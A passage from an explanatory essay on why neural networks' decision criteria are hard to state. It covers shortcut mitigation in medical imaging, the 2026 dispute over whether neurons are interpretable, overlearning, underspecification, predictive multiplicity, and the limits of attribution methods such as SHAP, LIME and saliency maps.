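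In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies of adapted foundation models in pathology and other kinds of medical imaging. They could confirm that the model had been independently tested on outside data in only 173 studies (24.5%). Only 10 studies reported whether the model's confidence was justified.

### Altered medical questions

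Language models can also get medical exam questions right for the wrong reasons. The question may have been in the model's training data, or the model may match a few words in it to a familiar answer. Testers can check for this by altering the question, much as DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays.

Suppose a model recommends the standard antibiotic for a patient with an infection. If a tester changes the patient's name or the order of the options, the recommendation should stay the same. If the tester adds that the patient is allergic to that antibiotic, the recommendation should change, but a model that has memorised the original question may still give the old answer. Using only one of these tests could mislead, because a model that always repeats the old answer passes the name test, and a model that changes its answer after any edit passes the allergy test.

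Another method is to replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". Bedi and colleagues did this in 2025 with questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. Every model they tested became less accurate, although the accuracy of models trained to reason at length fell the least. Those models are no longer current. Part of the drop may also have occurred simply because ruling out every option is harder than recognising a correct one.

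To check whether a model uses the images in its test questions, a tester can remove them. If the model scores 80% on four-option questions with the images and 60% without them, it can get most of its answers from the text alone, so the 80% is poor evidence that it can read a scan.

### How to train a network away from a shortcut

The hospital in the worked example could rebalance its training data by including nine copies of each of the 100 scans in which the marker and the diagnosis disagree. The marker would then agree with the diagnosis in only half of the training cases, while the shadow would still agree in about 85%, so a learner that picks one cue would pick the shadow. Its accuracy on ordinary scans from this hospital would fall from 90% to 85%, and a developer who looked only at the held-out test would think the network had got worse.

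Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains a network to reduce the error in whichever group has the highest error, instead of the average error. The hospital sorts its scans into four groups, according to whether the patient is sick and whether the marker is present. The marker rule is always wrong for sick patients without the marker and healthy patients with it, so its worst-group error is 100%. The shadow rule has an error of about 15% in every group. Group DRO can still fail because the two groups that the marker rule gets wrong have only 50 scans each, and a large network can memorise those scans and go on using the marker for everyone else.

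It takes less work for the hospital to retrain only the final layer, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This can work when the earlier layers have learned to detect the shadow but the final layer gives it too little weight. If the earlier layers never learned to detect the shadow, the retrained layer can't use it.

Feature separation divides the network's internal features into two sets, z₁ for predicting the diagnosis and z₂ for predicting the marker. Training then minimises

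prediction error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dependence is zero when z₁ contains no information about z₂. In a related method, adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the marker from the features, and training changes the features until it can't.

Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, compared such methods in experiments much like the worked example. MIMM-X is their own feature separation method. One task was to tell younger from older people using brain scans, and another was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For both tasks, they chose training data in which two irrelevant attributes each matched the right answer in 90% of cases. These were sex and source dataset for the brain scans, and sex and age for the X-rays.

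| Task and method | Accuracy, same association | Accuracy, no association | Accuracy, reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, ordinary training | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Brain scans, rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Brain scans, MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| Chest X-rays, rebalancing | 77.7% | 76.4% | 70.3% |
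| Chest X-rays, MIMM-X | 86.3% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X's accuracy on the brain scans hardly changed when the association was reversed. But rebalancing was nearly as accurate on the reversed data and almost 5 points more accurate when there was no association, although it more than tripled the size of the training set. MIMM-X also depended on a component that balances its different training goals. Without it, accuracy on the reversed brain scans fell to 33.2%.

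*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing, adversarial training and several forms of feature separation on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Combining rebalancing with feature separation worked best, and took about as much computation as rebalancing alone. Some networks with similar accuracy differed in how well they had separated the features, so accuracy alone didn't show how much information about the shortcut remained.

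Delzer and Bender's study used harder conditions, with little data and very few cases in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Methods that used explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which slightly alters training images to reverse the network's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. If removing the marker changes the network's decision from "sick" to "healthy", the method adds the altered scan with the label "sick".

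### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of these methods require developers to know what the shortcut is.

| Method | What developers must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing | which training cases have the shortcut cue |
| Group DRO | the group of each training case |
| Last-layer retraining | the groups of enough cases to make a small balanced set |
| Feature separation or adversarial training | which training cases have the shortcut cue |
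| Just Train Twice | nothing about the shortcut during training |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | no groups, but the right label for each altered image |

Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. In the worked example, these would mostly be the 100 scans on which the marker misleads. If some labels are wrong, as in the loan example, the method risks giving extra weight to the mislabelled cases too, because a network that answers them correctly is counted as wrong.

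Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically, using a program that clusters images by which parts most affected the network's decision. The program struggled when the features were complex or the smallest groups had very few cases. Whether such explanations reliably reveal a shortcut is a separate problem.

If the marker matched the diagnosis in every training case, as the source of the images did in the COVID-19 datasets, there would be no exceptions to repeat or give extra weight, so the hospital would have to collect some or create them by editing images.

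Even a hospital that knows about the marker can have trouble choosing the best network. Average accuracy on validation data from its own patients is higher for a network that uses the marker rule, so the hospital should instead compare accuracy on the group each network classifies least accurately. But 100 validation scans would include only about five sick patients without the marker, too few to measure accuracy reliably, as with the loan applicants with yearly pay. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the shortage of such cases also made it unreliable to choose between models or tune their settings.

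## Why can nobody state a network's decision criteria?

Most methods for training a network away from a shortcut require developers to know the shortcut, and they usually can't find it by reading the network. The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons for this kind of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy. The bank may refuse to publish its network because competitors would copy it or applicants would game it. The second is lack of expertise, since few applicants or loan officers could read the code if the bank did publish it. The third is the scale and form of the computation, which even the engineers who built the network may be unable to understand.

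A court order to open the bank's files won't help an applicant whose expert can't work out the decision criteria from the network's weights.

### What the weights show

The single unit from the first section has a criterion that anyone can state. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts default when twice the debt figure minus the job-stability figure is more than 0.3. A loan officer can check that rule against a file, or argue that it is unfair.

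Suppose the lender's network has 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, each of which outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise (a common alternative to the sigmoid). This network has 2,201 weights and constants, which is tiny by current standards. For any one applicant, some hidden units are on and the rest are off. For all applicants with the same on-off pattern, the decision depends on a weighted sum of the 20 inputs, much like the single unit's rule. Each pattern has its own weights, though, and 100 units with 20 inputs allow up to about 700 billion billion patterns. Real applicants would produce far fewer, but writing out the network's criterion would still require a separate rule for each pattern that occurs.

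A network's weights describe its decision criterion completely, but in a form nobody can use. A person needs a much shorter description that is still roughly true, and one may not exist.

The lender's inputs have names, such as "income", but an image network's inputs are pixels. In any network, the units between input and output have no names. Researchers who study what these units respond to usually call them neurons.

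### How four neurons can hold six facts

A network can spread a concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. For example, a layer with four neurons can keep track of six facts about an applicant by giving each fact its own pair of neurons. Yearly pay switches on neurons 1 and 2, a recent house move 1 and 3, and a foreign address 1 and 4, while three other facts use the remaining pairs. Someone who watches only neuron 1 will see it respond to yearly pay, house moves and foreign addresses, which have nothing obvious in common.

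The next layer can still recover the facts. To detect yearly pay, it adds the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts those of neurons 3 and 4. The result is 2 for yearly pay and 0 or −2 for any other single fact. This method fails when certain facts occur together, because two different pairs of facts can switch on all four neurons. This kind of packing, called superposition, therefore works best for facts that rarely occur together.

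Until recently, most researchers thought that large networks routinely mixed unrelated concepts in a single neuron. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this view, researchers first have to untangle the concepts, typically by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder, and then study that network instead of the original.

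### The 2026 dispute about neurons

Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, criticised it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in Inception's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

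Cammarata's main evidence for language models is an audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By its estimate, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the odd-looking combinations seem to arise as a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job.

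A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in ways that rely less on judgement. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, since even a vague description like "boats" would separate passages about ships from most other writing. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

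In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came to a similar conclusion by measuring something else. It looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread across neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still interpret them.

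The idea had some support before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

Critics doubt that this brings anyone much closer to understanding a whole model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The most concrete reply comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from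 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

The standard view probably overstated how tangled neurons are, at least in recent language models. But a list of what each neuron does doesn't give the network's decision criterion. In Tigges and colleagues' test, the model still used 320 neurons in each layer for each piece of text. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person would have to work out how hundreds of them in each layer combine to produce one output.

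### Attributes nobody asked for

A full list of a network's concepts might also include some that its developers never intended. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) uses "overlearning" to mean that a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes that are not part of the task. The term does not refer here to fitting accidents of the training data.

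They trained networks on several tasks and tested how well the activity in each network's last hidden layer could be used to predict a different attribute of the input. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of always guessing the most common answer.

| What the network learned to predict | What its activity revealed | Guessing | From the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
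| Gender from a face (another dataset) | which of 500 people it was | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| A patient's mortality risk | age group | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Whether a scene is indoors | the exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | which author it was | 6.9% | 38.5% |

The result for race is surprising because race and gender were almost unrelated in the photographs, so knowing someone's race could hardly have helped the network identify gender. Song and Shmatikov then trained gender networks on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. Accuracy for race was still between 60.8% and 62.0%. These networks could not have learned the difference from examples, so presumably the features useful for describing any face also happen to distinguish races.

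Trying to remove the attribute during training only partly worked. For faces, accuracy for race fell to about 53%, well above guessing, and gender accuracy hardly changed. For tweets, the network lost 18 percentage points of accuracy on its own task, while the accuracy of identifying the author fell by only 4. These methods can't remove an attribute that is missing from the training data.

The gender networks encoded race, but these results don't show that they relied on it. Even so, developers can't list what a network has learned by looking at the labels they gave it. A bank that deletes a sensitive column from its files can't assume that a network trained on those files doesn't represent the deleted information.

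### Underspecification

Reading a trained network's criterion is difficult, and training the same network again may produce a different criterion.

The branch 7 rule and the true rule fitted the bank's files equally well, so which one the network learned could depend on chance. This is called underspecification, which means that many networks fit the data and pass the held-out test but behave differently in use. The hospital's metal marker was different. The marker rule worked better than the shadow rule on the hospital's own scans, so a network trained in the ordinary way would tend to learn it every time.

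D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2. Then β could be 0.3 with D = 10, or 0.7 with D = 2, and both fit the early data equally well. In the first case, about 30% of the population is eventually infected at the same time, but in the second only about 5%. More precise counts from the same weeks wouldn't settle which is right. An epidemiologist needs other information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

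To test whether real networks have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary images, all 50 were about 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

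On average, two copies also gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images and for 51% of images in a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. With a larger network trained on far more images, these figures fell to 6% and 25%.

Retrained copies of a network can differ in ways that matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a network that judges how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each copy's associations between jobs and gender matched US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among copies that did about equally well on the ordinary test. The results of ten copies of an eye-disease network varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on their standard test.

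They also studied networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Blood tests follow the hospital's routine, so the time of a test carries information about how closely staff are watching the patient. The researchers shifted the times in the records and removed tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. This changed far more decisions in one network than in another that differed only in its random seed, and the changes were mostly in different cases. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the times did just as well on ordinary records, so the other networks hadn't needed the times to perform that well.

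A finding about one trained network may therefore not apply to its replacement. If an expert spent a year working out the bank's network's decision criterion, and the bank then retrained the network on the same files with a new random seed, the expert might have to start again.

### How often can two accurate networks disagree?

Predictive multiplicity means that several models do about equally well on a task but give different predictions for the same person. Suppose two networks make yes-or-no predictions about 100 loan applicants, and each gets 90 right. They disagree about an applicant only when one network is right and the other is wrong. They can therefore disagree about at most 20 applicants, which happens when their errors don't overlap, and they never disagree if they are wrong about the same 10 people.

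Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved the general version. If the best model has error rate R and a competing model's error is at most ε higher, they disagree on at most

2R + ε

of cases. They use two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them.

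One of their examples has the same structure as the borrowers who repay only if the repayment schedule matches their pay. With 25 people in each of the four combinations, a single unit has four best rules, each 75% accurate and wrong about a different combination. Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, and every person's prediction depends on which of the four the bank picks.

Using data on criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. These were simple linear models, and the researchers deliberately searched for the ones that disagreed most, so the figures are a worst case.

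Networks trained in the ordinary way usually disagree less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their combined confidence is well calibrated. Two networks that are 90% accurate would then disagree on about 10% of cases, half the maximum. D'Amour and colleagues' image networks were wrong on 24% of cases and disagreed on 16%, slightly less than this result would predict.

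Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 medical image networks, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The networks in each group did not differ significantly in accuracy, except for two networks in one group. The 50 copies of one type of blood-cell network disagreed on only 1.2% of images, while those of one type of breast-ultrasound network disagreed on 50%. Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate, but otherwise size made little difference.

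Counting only changed decisions can miss differences in risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If a bank uses the score to set an interest rate, the rate that person is offered could depend on which model the bank chose.

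### Are these decisions arbitrary?

Suppose half of the networks the bank could have trained would approve an applicant and half would refuse her. The bank can't justify a refusal by saying that its network is the most accurate, because others are just as accurate. The random seed used in training may be the only reason she was refused.

Loan officers disagree too, so her application might also have depended on which one read it. When networks disagree, the files often contain too little evidence to settle the case, and any firm answer would then be somewhat arbitrary. That is a fair defence of the network's accuracy, but it also suggests that the bank shouldn't present a close call as a clear result. Some variety might even help applicants, because if every bank used the same network, a person it wrongly refused would be refused everywhere.

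Recent work suggests that the worst-case figures exaggerate the problem. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the number of competing models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that many good models can largely agree about individuals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, points out that most research doesn't look beyond the model's output. Researchers have rarely checked whether differences between models change the final decision when an admissions officer makes it.

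One remedy is to train many networks and use the majority decision. Suppose 60% of possible networks would reject an applicant. A single network has a 40% chance of approving her, but a majority vote of 101 networks has only about a 2% chance. Voting helps much less if only 51% would reject her, because the majority would still approve her about 42% of the time. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore recommend making no prediction when too few networks agree. In their experiments, this made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable.

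Voting among networks trained on the same files can't remove every source of chance. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) examines how predictions depend on chance in the data, which the developer can't control. If a few of the bank's borrowers five years ago had been different people, all 101 networks might have judged this applicant differently.

Agreement among the networks also doesn't prove that they are right. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies misclassified, so a vote could not reveal those errors. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging networks may do worse on unfamiliar data than carefully choosing one that meets additional requirements. If 80 of the bank's 101 networks had learned the branch 7 rule, the majority vote would follow it too. The bank would also have 101 sets of weights to read instead of one.

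## Can explanation methods recover the criteria?

An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs to know which parts of her file led to the refusal, but she doesn't need to understand every weight in the bank's network. Explanation methods address this narrower question, one decision at a time. Most of them produce attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each input feature contributed to the output. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the output. An unfaithful explanation can still look convincing, so researchers have had to test the methods.

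### How the methods work

A gradient map shows how much the network's score would change if each input changed slightly. The single unit in the first section gave an applicant a default score of 0.69. At that point, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.69 × 0.31 and the weight on debt is 2, so the score rises at a rate of about 0.43 per unit of extra debt. It falls at a rate of about 0.21 per unit of extra job stability. In an image network, the same calculation gives a value for every pixel, and plotting these values shows where the network is most sensitive.

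Gradients can miss an important feature. The strange applicant with ten times the debt had a score of 0.99998, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so both gradients are close to zero even though the debt produced the score. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this by computing gradients at small steps between a baseline input, such as a black image, and the real input. It averages the gradients for each feature and multiplies that average by how much the feature changed from the baseline. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for several noisy copies of the input.

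LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only black-box access, meaning that the user can query the network but can't inspect its weights. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants with some parts removed at random, and record the network's score for each.
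3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few of the parts, minimising the weighted sum of (network's score − linear model's score)².

The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this method can't explain everything. If a network calls every sepia photograph "retro", no patch of the image is responsible. And if the network's scores are highly nonlinear even close to the original input, no linear model will fit them.

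Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of a method called SHAP. The attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the network's average score when only the features in S are known. This amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the score changes when feature i is added, and averaging those changes.

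Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives additive attributions with certain desirable properties, including that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's score and its average score, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The formula takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample of subsets. Most networks also can't handle missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps with values from other files. It often treats the features as independent when it does this, which can produce a file for a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

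A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the single unit refuses the applicant with a debt figure of 0.8 and a job-stability figure of 0.5. It would approve her if her debt figure were 0.4, or if her debt figure were 0.48 and her stability figure were 0.66. The second version is closer to her real file overall, but the first changes only one feature. Both explanations are correct, so somebody has to choose which one to give her.

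### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender looks at two conditions, steady income and low debt, and a higher score is better for the applicant. One model approves only applicants who meet both conditions, another averages the two, and a third approves anyone who meets at least one.

| Model | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Attribution to each condition |
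|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Averages them | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Requires either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the Shapley values for an applicant who meets both conditions, measured against one who meets neither. Each value is a feature's average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In the model that requires both conditions, steady income adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.5. In the averaging model, it adds 0.5 in either order. In the model that requires either condition, it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which also averages 0.5.

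If this applicant lost her steady income, her score would fall to 0 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, and would stay at 1 under the third. The attributions reasonably divide a one-point difference evenly between two conditions, but they don't show what would happen if one of them changed, which is what she wants to know.

Other methods can do better here. A counterfactual separates the first model from the third, because removing one condition changes the decision in only one of them. LIME separates all three, with coefficients close to 1, 0.5 and 0, if it gives nearly all the weight to variants with at most one condition removed. If it weights all four combinations equally, its coefficients are 0.5 for all three models.

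### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over some baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

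Suppose an auditor uses such an attribution to decide whether a little more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Call the chance of correctly recognising a rise the specificity and the chance of correctly recognising a fall the sensitivity, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves this, with 0.5 for each.

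The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some baseline cases lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. (The proof would also work for features with many separate values, but the yes-or-no conditions above are only an illustration.)
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest near the applicant, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

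The proof relies on the baseline. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000. Changing a network's scores for people who earn £80,000, while leaving its scores near £30,000 the same, changes the average score and therefore the attribution to income. Adjusting these distant scores can give two networks the same attribution even though extra income helps the applicant in one and hurts her in the other.

This concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, perhaps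 because networks trained on these are fairly simple, but on images every method performed close to guessing.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

They recommend deciding exactly what to test and then querying the network many times. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries will detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole image.

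*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank's files record both monthly pay and annual pay. Because of underspecification, two training runs may produce one network that relies on monthly pay and another that relies on annual pay. A faithful ranking would differ between the two networks, so it wouldn't be stable. The bank can avoid this conflict by calling the two features tied, but then the ranking is incomplete.

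### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two simpler tests for methods that highlight parts of an image. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, as in the random-label experiment, until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

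Gradient maps and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Integrated gradients was in between. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird and might have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

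*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that one, and its maps differed from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

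### Searching for an unknown shortcut

A developer usually wants an explanation to reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

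When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the maps generally highlighted it. But the maps often highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it. The table shows how closely the maps matched the tag's position (1 is a perfect match).

| Task and method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
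| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The two columns are nearly the same for the dog photographs, so a highlighted tag was hardly any evidence that the network used it. Guided Backprop matched the tag best, perhaps because it tends to highlight anything with sharp edges. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

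Adebayo and colleagues then considered a developer who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. They concluded that the maps could not reveal the problem with certainty. The maps of the two kinds of network did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37 for gradients on the bone-age task, but a developer normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and is more optimistic that some of them can detect it.

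Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, also rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a network with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 when people saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw explanations but had no warning about shortcuts. The explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the network. Among people who had a warning, only those using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of the tag first.

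### Shortcuts that attribution has exposed

Researchers have nevertheless used attribution to find shortcuts that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. For pictures of horses, the relevance for one classifier was concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

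That classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. The neural network trained on the same pictures used the horse and rider, but it had a different shortcut. The developers had padded the borders to make every picture square, and the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the resulting plain blue padding. People who inspected the maps by eye had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that groups similar maps, then confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

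LIME has had similar successes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier (again not a neural network) that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", a word from the message header. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

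In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to every recording of happy speech in a collection. This raised a network's AUC for happiness from 0.761 to 0.943. The researchers uncovered the shortcut with a method related to LIME, but having added the coughs themselves, they knew what to look for. The results for drum recordings, where they knew which moments mattered, were more troubling. A common way of scoring explanations is to remove the segments an explanation rates most important and measure how far the output falls. This score ranked SHAP as the best method, but SHAP was the worst when compared with the known answers.

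These successes are compatible with the planted-shortcut study. The source tag and the word "Posting" were easy to see and obviously irrelevant, and the researchers examined inputs that contained them. For the tag and the padding, the researchers also changed the suspected cue and checked the output, which would have exposed a false alarm. Image sharpness and contrast, which separated the classes in one public COVID-19 dataset, would be much harder to spot on a map because they have no particular location. Attributions are therefore a good way to find possible shortcuts, but a map that shows nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a network has no shortcut.

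### How much one explanation can rule out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what the recipient of an explanation can conclude from it with certainty. The analysis starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that give the known decision. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was possible before. Otherwise, the recipient has learned nothing reliable about how the model treats anyone else.

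By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A model can always match any finite number of reported explanations and still behave differently right next to the points they explain.

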